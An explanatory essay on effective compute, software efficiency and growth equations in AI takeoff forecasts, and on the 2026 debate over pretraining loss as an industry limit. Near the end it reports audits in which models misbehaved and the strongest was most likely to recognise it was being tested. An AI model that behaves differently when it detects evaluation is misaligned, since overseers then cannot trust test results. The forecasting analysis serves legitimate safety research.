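# Effective compute and software efficiency as stand-ins for intelligence in AI takeoff models

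## Effective compute and the intelligence explosion argument

Effective compute measures the input to developing an AI system. It is the number of arithmetic operations used to develop the system, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Forecasters build quantitative models of AI takeoff around this measure. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching people at some tasks to far exceeding them. The term also refers to the speed of this change.

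Since the 1960s, writers on AI have argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway process. Takeoff models build on this argument, which those writers usually stated in terms of intelligence rather than effective compute. Critics replied that intelligence may not be a single quantity, or may have no units, which would make it hard to say exactly what an intelligence "explosion" is. Effective compute has units, so using it in place of intelligence might answer the critics, or it might only move the disputed assumption to another part of the calculation.

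### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, he wrote, and leave human intelligence far behind.

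Good went from "better machines" to "explosion" in a single sentence, and the philosopher David Chalmers filled in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from a machine, built by people, that is more intelligent than any person. It is better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, the second is more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so if every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

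Good's definition of the first machine doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence, because a machine that outperforms every human at every intellectual activity is ahead however we weigh the different abilities. But we need a scale to compare that machine with the next one. If the second machine is better at proving theorems but worse at planning experiments, we have to weigh the gain against the loss before we can call it more intelligent. To say that the series goes *far* beyond human intelligence, we also have to say how big the steps are.

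Some critics hold that there are many ways of evaluating a thinking system and that none of them deserves the name "intelligence". Others accept that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists summarise in a general factor, *g*, but doubt that abilities must be correlated in the same way in machines. Chalmers takes both doubts seriously and adds a difficulty about units. If the argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. For example, four machines that score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on one measure would score 1, 2, 3 and 4 if each score were replaced by its logarithm to base 2. The machines and their order would be unchanged, but each score would be one point higher than the last instead of double it.

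Chalmers's remedy is to admit only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. That may be enough for a philosophical argument, but it is little help to a forecaster, who can't derive a doubling time from intuition. Yet claims about an explosion are often numerical. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes the thesis it criticises as one on which self-improving agents quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the phrase has a definite meaning only if "ten times as intelligent" has one.

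### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. It replaces intelligence with a "self-amplifying cognitive capacity", G, where increases in G "go along with proportionate (or greater) increases in the ability to create" systems that have G. The argument then also requires that people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and that G correlates with some capacity H that we care about, so that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. In Good's version, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests that programming ability might serve as G and some specific reasoning ability as H.

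Formally, let G assign a positive number to every system, and let G′ be the highest G that a system can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if we can create something with more G than we have, and if from there on, whenever G rises by some factor, G′ rises by at least the same factor. Suppose the first machine has δ times our G. It can then build a machine with at least δ times its own G, and so can each of its descendants. After *n* generations, G has grown by a factor of at least δ<sup>n</sup>. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations if each machine has 10 per cent more G than its maker, and seven if each has twice as much.

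The derivation uses ratios, so a ranking of systems alone would not support it. Chalmers's version of the argument no longer assumes that all mental abilities rise together, but it still relies on a *self-applicable scalar*, a single quantity where the amount a system has determines how well it can produce more. The argument previously assumed that intelligence was such a scalar. Chalmers instead defines G as one, which leaves open whether anything in the world fits the definition.

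Whether G correlates with H is a separate empirical question. An explosion in programming ability that did not improve abilities in science or warfare would be a much smaller event than the one Good described. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations a substantive open question, but he notes that the argument requires less than it appears to. The correlation has to hold only within one class of systems, such as a single architecture. It is also enough if G correlates with the ability to *create* systems that have H.

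Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might lead to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. Chalmers finds larger returns more plausible, and points out that the relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it doesn't give units for design ability, and whether Turing was a little or a great deal better than average depends on the scale.

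In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher who has long argued that an explosion is likely, recast the dispute as one about the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional mental work a system gets by spending mental work on larger, faster or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. A reaction dies away if *k* is below one. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. If a machine that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*, its *k* is in effect below one and the explosion dies away. Yudkowsky does not offer the reactor as evidence about AI, and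 the analogy calls for caution because nobody has an instrument that can count mental work the way instruments count neutrons, which are all alike.

Economists have since made the point about returns more precise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes and rejects Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" occur. Even if AI can do all of AI research, an explosion may not follow, because ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may become a bottleneck. Acceleration sustains itself only if a 1 per cent rise in the level of the technology raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. At exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential, and below that the growth rate falls.

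### Four requirements

The assumption that looked like one assumption in 1965 comes apart into four requirements:

1. **Ranking.** A single quantity puts AI systems in order, from less capable to more capable.
2. **Units.** "Twice as much" of the quantity means something, so that growth rates do not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.
3. **Self-application.** Having more of the quantity makes a system better at producing more of it.
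4. **Sufficient return.** Each round of improvement yields enough to keep the process going, even as further improvements get harder to find.

A quantity can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Chess ratings, for example, rank chess programs quite well, but a program with a higher rating is no better at writing chess programs. A quantity could also meet the ranking, units and self-application requirements and still stop growing early, as in the series that stops at 21 per cent. The sections that follow apply all four requirements to each part of a takeoff model.

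### What effective compute measures

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. *Training* means adjusting those values until the system performs well. In *pretraining*, the first stage for a language model, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *Post-training* is everything developers do to the model afterwards. It includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and adding tools and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model work through a task in steps. *Inference* means running the finished model.

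*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) sketches a customer-service system that goes through all of these stages. Developers pretrain a model on internet text until it writes passable English, then train it further on transcripts of service calls. Inference occurs when the model replies to a customer who calls. Ratings from customers or supervisors are then used for another round of reinforcement learning.

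*Physical compute*, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10<sup>23</sup> of them. *Software efficiency*, S, expresses how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to a base year. If developers today need a tenth of the operations that they would have needed in 2020 to reach the same level, S is 10, with 2020 as the base. Papers also call this algorithmic efficiency and often write it as A. *Effective compute*, E, is the product:

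E = C × S

Suppose a company trains its next model on ten times as many chips as the last one, for the same length of time, with software that is five times as efficient. The new model has fifty times the effective compute of the old one. A rival that kept the old software would need fifty times as many chips as the old model used to match it in the same time.

The measure consists mostly of that equivalence. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson states explicitly that doubling the quality of software has exactly the same effect as doubling the quantity of physical compute, and he counts every kind of algorithmic progress as more effective compute per operation. Unlike "intelligence", effective compute has a clear unit, an operation with base-year software, so nobody has to rely on intuition to know what twice as much of it means.

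Effective compute, though, is an input. A model with twice the effective compute of another has had the equivalent of twice the training, which leaves open how much more it can do. So effective compute is not itself a cognitive capacity in Chalmers's sense. It becomes a candidate for G only when combined with a rule for what a system with a given amount of it can do, above all in AI research. It ranks systems by ability only if systems with equal effective compute perform about equally well, whether they got it from chips or from software.

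The definition also cannot measure an advance that achieves what no amount of training with older methods could. Software efficiency compares the compute needed now with the compute needed using the old methods, so S would have no finite value for such an advance. Davidson lists among the assumptions of the Open Philanthropy report that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. Yudkowsky expected a shift of this kind to upset compute-based forecasts, much as no amount of engineering effort in 1900 would have produced the aeroplanes of 1920. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, no such shift has happened so far, and better software has behaved like a multiplier on compute. This is fair evidence for the measure over the range of systems that developers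 have built, but weaker evidence for the far more advanced systems to which takeoff models apply it.

### How the measure entered forecasting

The "TAI" in the title of Ajeya Cotra's report stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer would be able to afford it. Compute is attractive partly because it is easy to measure, whereas "data" and "algorithms" have no standard units, as the research group Epoch AI explains in a summary of the report. Cotra used the human brain as a guide to the amount required. The central estimates ran from about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, on an analogy with one person's childhood and early adulthood, to about 10<sup>41</sup>, on an analogy with the whole of evolution since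 the first neurons. The report treated better algorithms as a steady reduction in the computation required. Three years later Davidson put effective compute at the centre of the Open Philanthropy model and added the feedback loop that Good had described, with AI taking over a growing share of the research that improves software and chips. On the same assumptions about training requirements, this brought the median date for human-level AI forward from 2053 to 2043.

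Both forecasts were too slow, mainly because they underestimated growth in software efficiency (S). Cotra had based the rate of software progress largely on one paper about image classifiers, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. The compute needed to match a well-known 2012 program had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra admitted spending less time on this part of the model than on any other, and assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because progress on a narrow benchmark probably overstates progress on a broad task. According to Astral Codex Ten, software efficiency at the frontier roughly tripled each year, while the forecasts had assumed growth of about 30 per cent. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. With the newer growth figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

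## Writing the growth equation for software

A takeoff model needs a rule for how fast software efficiency (S) will grow. Cotra's steady rate excludes the feedback loop in Good's argument. Later model builders borrowed a rule from growth economics, in which the pace of progress depends on the amount of current research and on how much progress researchers have already made. Economists developed the rule over about forty years to describe a whole economy's technology, which they express as one number.

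### Technology as one number

Moses Abramovitz (1956), in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*, compared the American economy of 1869–78 with that of 1944–53. Output per person had roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per person had fallen slightly, while capital per person (including land, buildings and machinery) had tripled. Abramovitz combined labour and capital into one index, weighting labour about three times as heavily because it earned about three times as much of national income. The index had risen by only 14 per cent, so output per unit of input must have risen by about 250 per cent. Economists knew little about what caused this rise, and Abramovitz called its size "some sort of measure of our ignorance" about economic growth.

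Robert Solow gave this kind of calculation its theoretical foundation in 1957. Let Y be output, K capital, L labour and *a* the share of income that goes to capital. The growth of technology, A, is then what remains after subtracting the growth of the inputs:

growth of A = growth of Y − *a* × growth of K − (1 − *a*) × growth of L

Economists call this remainder the Solow residual. Nobody observes A directly, so it includes anything that raises output but isn't counted as an input. Abramovitz suspected that spending on health, education and research inflated it in this way. The residual measures pure technological improvement only if markets are also competitive and doubling every input exactly doubles output. Under those conditions, a surge in demand for an industry's products should leave its residual unchanged. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* reports that a great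 many industries fail this test, apparently because of increasing returns and market power.

Software efficiency is also a residual. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate it by taking the improvement in AI performance, subtracting the part that extra training compute would explain, and attributing the rest to better algorithms. If a developer improves a model by spending more on training data and nobody counts that spending, the gain looks like better software.

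### Why growth needs more and more researchers

The residual measures how fast technology grew but doesn't explain why. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) models technology as the product of deliberate research. In this model, A is the number of designs for new goods. Designs are *nonrival*, meaning any number of people can use one at the same time. The ability to add, by contrast, is tied to a person, who can be in only one place at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

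When some inputs are nonrival, doubling all inputs can more than double output. Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. The firm can double the amount of storage it produces by building a second factory and hiring a second workforce, without a second design. If it had also spent twice as many hours on the design, it could have developed a 30-megabyte drive and tripled its output.

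New designs appear at a rate dA/dt, which depends on the skilled labour in research, H, and on the existing stock of designs:

dA/dt = δ H A

The constant δ measures how productive research is. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH, so a fixed body of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. Each new design makes the researchers more productive by just enough to keep that rate constant. Romer acknowledged that this depends on the rate of new designs being exactly proportional to A, and that unbounded growth is therefore "more like an assumption than a result". He considered it an empirical question whether research opportunities are running out, which this kind of theory could not settle.

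The equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took up the same conflict with post-war experience. Jones modified Romer's model to fit the record. With L as the number of researchers, the modified equation is

dA/dt = δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

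and the growth rate is δ L<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>−β</sup>. If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. For growth to stay steady, L<sup>λ</sup> has to rise as fast as A<sup>β</sup>. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, technology therefore grows at λ*n*/β. In the long run the pace depends on population growth, because a country cannot go on for ever moving a larger share of its people into research.

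In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues examined research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology raises the output of new ideas by well under 1 per cent. In the notation above, 1−β is well below one, so β is clearly positive. Steady progress in these industries has required ever more research effort.

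### The equation for software

Replacing A with software efficiency and L with research effort gives the equation behind most takeoff models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, both start from a version of it:

dS/dt = δ R<sup>λ</sup> S<sup>1−β</sup>

- S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how much it rises per unit of time.
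- R is research effort, which combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and the compute spent on experiments into one number.
- δ is a constant. Modellers choose it so that the equation gives a known rate of progress at the start.
- λ lies between zero and one and reflects the duplication that occurs when many researchers work in parallel. With λ = 0.6, doubling research effort raises the pace by 52 per cent. Davidson and Houlden illustrate the limit with the remark that nine women can't make a baby in a month.
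- β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same research effort produces a growth rate 29 per cent lower after S has doubled. Some easy gains come only once: Tadepalli's example is removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web.

The exponent 1−β combines two opposite effects. Better software and accumulated knowledge help researchers find the next improvement, but the easiest improvements run out. If β is positive, the second effect is strong enough that growth slows unless research effort rises.

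Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI systems and experiments into R so that they can use the history of human research to predict what AI research will achieve. They note that this assumes that all the inputs interact with earlier progress in the same way. If AI researchers exhausted the easy ideas faster than people do, for example, a β estimated from human research would be too low for AI research.

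With R fixed and β above zero, the growth rate of S falls as S rises, so the equation does not yet produce an intelligence explosion. Growth slows in the same way in Jones's economy when the number of researchers is fixed.

### When software does the research

Technology in an economy does no research itself. Better disk drives may help engineers, but the number of engineers depends on population and schooling. There is an indirect route, in which better technology raises incomes and people invest some of the extra income in research equipment. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, include this route by adding capital to the equation for new ideas:

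dA/dt = B K<sup>b</sup> L<sup>c</sup> A<sup>θ</sup>

They assume that *b* + θ is below one, which keeps the growth rate from exploding. Technology then grows in the long run at (*b* + *c*)/(1 − *b* − θ) times the rate of population growth. If θ is 0.5 and *c* is 0.4, values that Besiroglu and colleagues consider consistent with existing estimates, raising *b* from 0.1 to 0.3 increases this multiple from 1.25 to 3.5. The multiple grows without limit as *b* approaches 0.5. Takeoff modelers drop the assumption and ask whether *b* + θ exceeds one for software.

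Software has a more direct route, because it can run the researchers. Research skill has always been like Romer's ability to add, tied to one body and expensive to reproduce. In an AI system that can do research, the skill is part of the software, and another copy costs almost nothing to make. Each copy still needs its own chip time, but if software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Tadepalli compares such gains to population growth among automated researchers. In Jones's model, population growth comes from outside the model and sets the long-run pace of growth, whereas here it comes from better software.

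To put this into the equation, let research effort rise with software efficiency:

R = *k* S<sup>ε</sup>

The exponent ε is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that a 1 per cent change in another causes. If ε is one, software that is 1 per cent better adds 1 per cent to research effort. If ε is 0.5, it adds half a per cent. Substituting for R gives

dS/dt = δ *k*<sup>λ</sup> S<sup>λε</sup> S<sup>1−β</sup>

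and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt)/S = δ *k*<sup>λ</sup> S<sup>λε−β</sup>

Everything in front of S on the right is constant, so the outcome depends on the sign of λε − β. Growth accelerates if λε is greater than β, is exponential if the two are equal, and slows down if λε is smaller. Dividing the condition for acceleration by β gives ε × (λ/β) > 1. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to software research*, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli lists published central estimates of *r* between 0.8 and 4.

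The exponent ε represents self-application, the third of the four requirements for an explosion. The other exponents describe the return on research, regardless of who does it. If ε were zero, a thousandfold improvement in software would add nothing to research effort.

The models differ in how they set ε. Davidson and Houlden describe a period in which AI does all AI research. They assume that available mental work rises in proportion to software while experiment compute stays fixed. They model research effort as the product of mental work and experiment compute, each raised to the power of 0.5. ε is therefore 0.5, and doubling the software raises research effort by about 41 per cent.

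Tadepalli assumes that people still do some research tasks and that progress on one task cannot fully make up for slow work on another. Extra copies of an AI system then achieve little if most of them are waiting for a person to finish a task. Under these assumptions, ε approaches the smaller of two numbers as technology advances. One reflects how quickly AI systems get more work out of each chip, and the other reflects how quickly the tasks that only people can do shrink as a share of research.

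Cunningham and colleagues split ε into two factors: how much AI capabilities rise when software efficiency rises, and how much research effort rises when capabilities do. They have almost no evidence for the second factor. Economic history can inform estimates of β, but it is little help with ε because past technologies did not do research themselves. Estimates of ε have to come from measurements of AI systems at work or from assumptions about them.

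### Ten doublings

The equation implies that each doubling of S takes 2<sup>β−λε</sup> times as long as the one before, a result Davidson and Houlden also derive. Doublings therefore get faster when λε is greater than β. Because this factor applies at every doubling, small differences in the exponents have large effects over time.

Suppose β is 0.5, ε is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. The time they take depends on λ:

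| λ | λε − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.2 months | about 45 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.35 | −0.15 | 6 months | 9.1 months | 15.3 months | about 100 months |

All three cases look the same during the first doubling. Even in the fastest case, the second doubling takes 5.6 months instead of six, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data on AI progress. By the tenth doubling, software in the top row improves almost five times as fast as in the bottom row.

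If the top row continued forever, the doubling times would add up to about 90 months, and S would become infinite at that point. Real software must have some limit, so Davidson and Houlden lower *r* by a fixed amount at each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first software that can fully automate AI research, and call this estimate a massive remaining uncertainty.

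They use 0.6 for λ, and say they know of no good evidence about its value. Holding β at 0.5 and lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.35 would turn an acceleration into a slowdown, as in the table. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is less sensitive to this uncertainty because they estimate *r* directly, by comparing the growth of software with the growth of research inputs. If *r* is fixed, a lower λ implies a lower β, so changing λ affects how quickly the pace of progress changes but not whether progress accelerates.

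### Changing the scale

Chalmers's difficulty about units applies to S as much as to intelligence, since a forecaster could square every value of S or replace it with its logarithm. The growth condition still holds after squaring but not after taking the logarithm.

Let T be any positive power of S, so that T = S<sup>k</sup>. The growth rate of T is *k* times the growth rate of S, so both accelerate or both slow down. The growth equation for T has the same form and the same λ, but its exponents are β/*k* and ε/*k*. Since λε/*k* is greater than β/*k* exactly when λε is greater than β, the condition gives the same answer for T as for S. Tadepalli can therefore derive conditions for an explosion from an equation that describes a level of AI technology with "no natural units", because those conditions depend only on ratios of exponents, in which *k* cancels.

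Davidson and Houlden use a scale of this kind, which measures software in parallel copies. A doubling is any improvement as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI system at work. They estimate that training efficiency doubles every six months. They judge that each of these doublings is worth more than a doubling of copies, because developers can use it to train a more capable system, and conclude that software measured in copies doubles every three months. One doubling on the training scale is therefore two on the copies scale, so *k* = 2. The top row of the table, with β = 0.5 and ε = 1, becomes β = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, which are Davidson and Houlden's median values, and growth accelerates on either scale.

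Forecasters have to take both exponents from the same scale. Someone who combined β = 0.5 from the training scale with ε = 0.5 from the copies scale would compare 0.3 with 0.5 and wrongly conclude that progress slows down.

Taking the logarithm of S changes more. Suppose S starts at 1 and the software's score is the number of times its efficiency has doubled, which is the base-2 logarithm of S. In the top row of the table, the score rises from 0 to 10 in 45 months, and each point takes less time than the last. But the score's growth rate falls. The score takes 5.6 months to double from 1 to 2, 10.1 months from 2 to 4, and 16.4 months from 4 to 8. Its growth rate would begin to rise only after about fourteen points, although the growth rate of S rises from the start.

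The equation needs only part of the requirement of units, which is that every doubling count as the same size of step, whether large or small. S arguably meets this condition, because each doubling halves the operations developers need to reach the same performance. The logarithmic score does not, because doubling it from 1 to 2 takes one halving of the operations, while doubling it from 4 to 8 takes four. Changing the scale also doesn't affect the forecast dates. Software that is 1,024 times as efficient arrives after 45 months whether a forecaster plots S, its square or its logarithm.

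The scale matters again when a model adds a measure of capability between software and research. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. They define capability as the exponential of this score and estimate that a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. If they had squared their measure of capability, that figure would have been 13, and the response of research effort to capability would have been half as large. Their product, ε, would not have changed, so the choice of scale does not affect whether software accelerates, but it does affect how capability growth is described. The index has risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so if S grows exponentially with compute fixed, the index rises linearly while its exponential grows exponentially.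 A forecaster can therefore describe the same software progress as either steady gains or exponential growth in capability.

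## Choosing a measure of performance

Software efficiency (S) is the compute saved at a fixed level of performance, so a forecaster has to choose a measure of performance before calculating S. Suppose a new training method matches the old level of text prediction with half the compute and the old score on a mathematics test with a tenth of it, but makes no difference to long programming jobs. Depending on the measure, S has doubled, risen tenfold or stayed the same, and a growth equation fitted to S will give a different forecast for each measure. Forecasters and AI companies mostly measure performance by how well a model predicts text, an index that combines its scores on many tests, or the length of the tasks it can finish.

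### Effective compute as loss in other units

*Pretraining loss* is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, before any post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth. The tester repeats this over text the model has not trained on and averages the results. The average is also called log-perplexity, because *perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely words.

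When developers train a series of models with the same software and increasing amounts of compute, the losses lie close to a smooth curve:

L = L<sub>∞</sub> + a·E<sup>−α</sup>

L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because no model could predict every word a person will write. The rest, L − L<sub>∞</sub>, is the *reducible loss*. Forecasters find *a* and α by fitting the curve to models that use base-year software, for which effective compute (E) and physical compute (C) are equal.

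Now take a model that uses newer software. Its effective compute is the amount of compute with which base-year software would have reached the same loss. Solving the equation for E gives that amount:

E = (a / (L − L<sub>∞</sub>))<sup>1/α</sup>

The right-hand side depends on the new model only through its loss. Two models with equal loss therefore have equal effective compute, even if they differ in other ways, and a model with lower loss has more. Effective compute in this sense is loss converted into units of compute, and S is effective compute divided by the physical compute the developer used.

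The same series of models can look slow on a chart of loss and very fast on a chart of effective compute, because halving the reducible loss multiplies effective compute, E, by 2<sup>1/α</sup>. That factor is about 100 when α is 0.15, 1,024 when α is 0.10 and 32 when α is 0.20. With α at 0.15, a tenfold rise in effective compute removes 29 per cent of the reducible loss.

An error in α has a limited effect on a model of a software-only explosion. If physical compute stays fixed, the error only raises S to some positive power, and the growth rate of any such power rises exactly when the growth rate of S does. An error in L<sub>∞</sub> matters more because it rescales later improvements by a different amount from earlier ones.

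### Pachocki's case for perplexity

Loss is a sensible measure of performance if better prediction brings better performance at everything else. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook or a contract requires some knowledge of chemistry or law, so loss alone might reflect competence across many fields. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* adds that text prediction is also a form of compression, and that researchers had long suspected that prediction and compression are the essence of intelligence. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits when its words have a higher predicted probability, so a lower loss means a smaller file.

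In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by comparing how well language models compress text with their average benchmark scores, which they took as a measure of intelligence. They found a nearly linear relationship. This supports using loss to rank the models they compared, but gives weaker support for extrapolating beyond them. Most smooth curves look straight over a short stretch, and this one must bend somewhere because no model can score above 100 per cent.

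On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss as a common measure for the whole industry. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large body of data. Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's own models, measured on the company's internal source code. Companies usually keep such figures secret. Members of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*, joked that "a model is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a company's single store of code. They explained that OpenAI uses this code because it has never been public, so a model cannot have memorised it.

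GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from the same month has reached 0.732. Perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the unreleased model.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss is practical for this purpose because it saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It might also give early warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they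 will be.

That admission points to a gap in the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Even if loss ranks models correctly, people have learned only afterwards which capabilities came with each reduction in loss.

Converting OpenAI's figures into effective compute also requires a value of L<sub>∞</sub> for its source code, which OpenAI has not given. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. With an illustrative α of 0.15, that fall amounts to a 6-fold rise in effective compute if L<sub>∞</sub> is 0.3, an 18-fold rise if it is 0.5, and a 69-fold rise if it is 0.6.

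### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in return and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection was to using it as a limit, mainly because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports the figures:

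| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They score far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A limit somewhere between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. (The Claude losses come from different test data and different units, so they are comparable only with one another.)

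The table shows that a takeoff model can't use loss to rank finished systems, because o3 has almost the same effective compute as GPT-4o on a loss-based measure. OpenAI's whole chart shows a similar pattern, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which arrived almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

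This does not entirely refute Pachocki's thesis. If post-training harnesses abilities that pretraining created, a base model with lower loss may still be the better starting point for the same post-training. The figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not test that, since the two models had different post-training. But takeoff models need a measure of how well finished AI systems do research, because those are the systems that do it.

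Kaplan also objected that a company under a limit could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate late in training, since customers do not pay for low loss. To make a capability index look worse, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. Kaplan's other objection was that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits, four recent models that went through post-training together misbehaved less the stronger their base model was. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the strongest of the four was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track other measures, including capability after training and how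 much AI speeds up AI research.

Kaplan's evidence does favour loss over one older measure, physical training compute. Algorithms have improved so fast that physical compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each to train. If physical compute explains little of the difference between models, most of the growth in E = C × S must come from S, and the choice of performance measure matters more.

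### How much progress loss leaves out

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise at constant loss, but they don't give a typical rate. In November 2026, Ivanov estimated one in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The models had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, then fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch's index from that loss and the release date.

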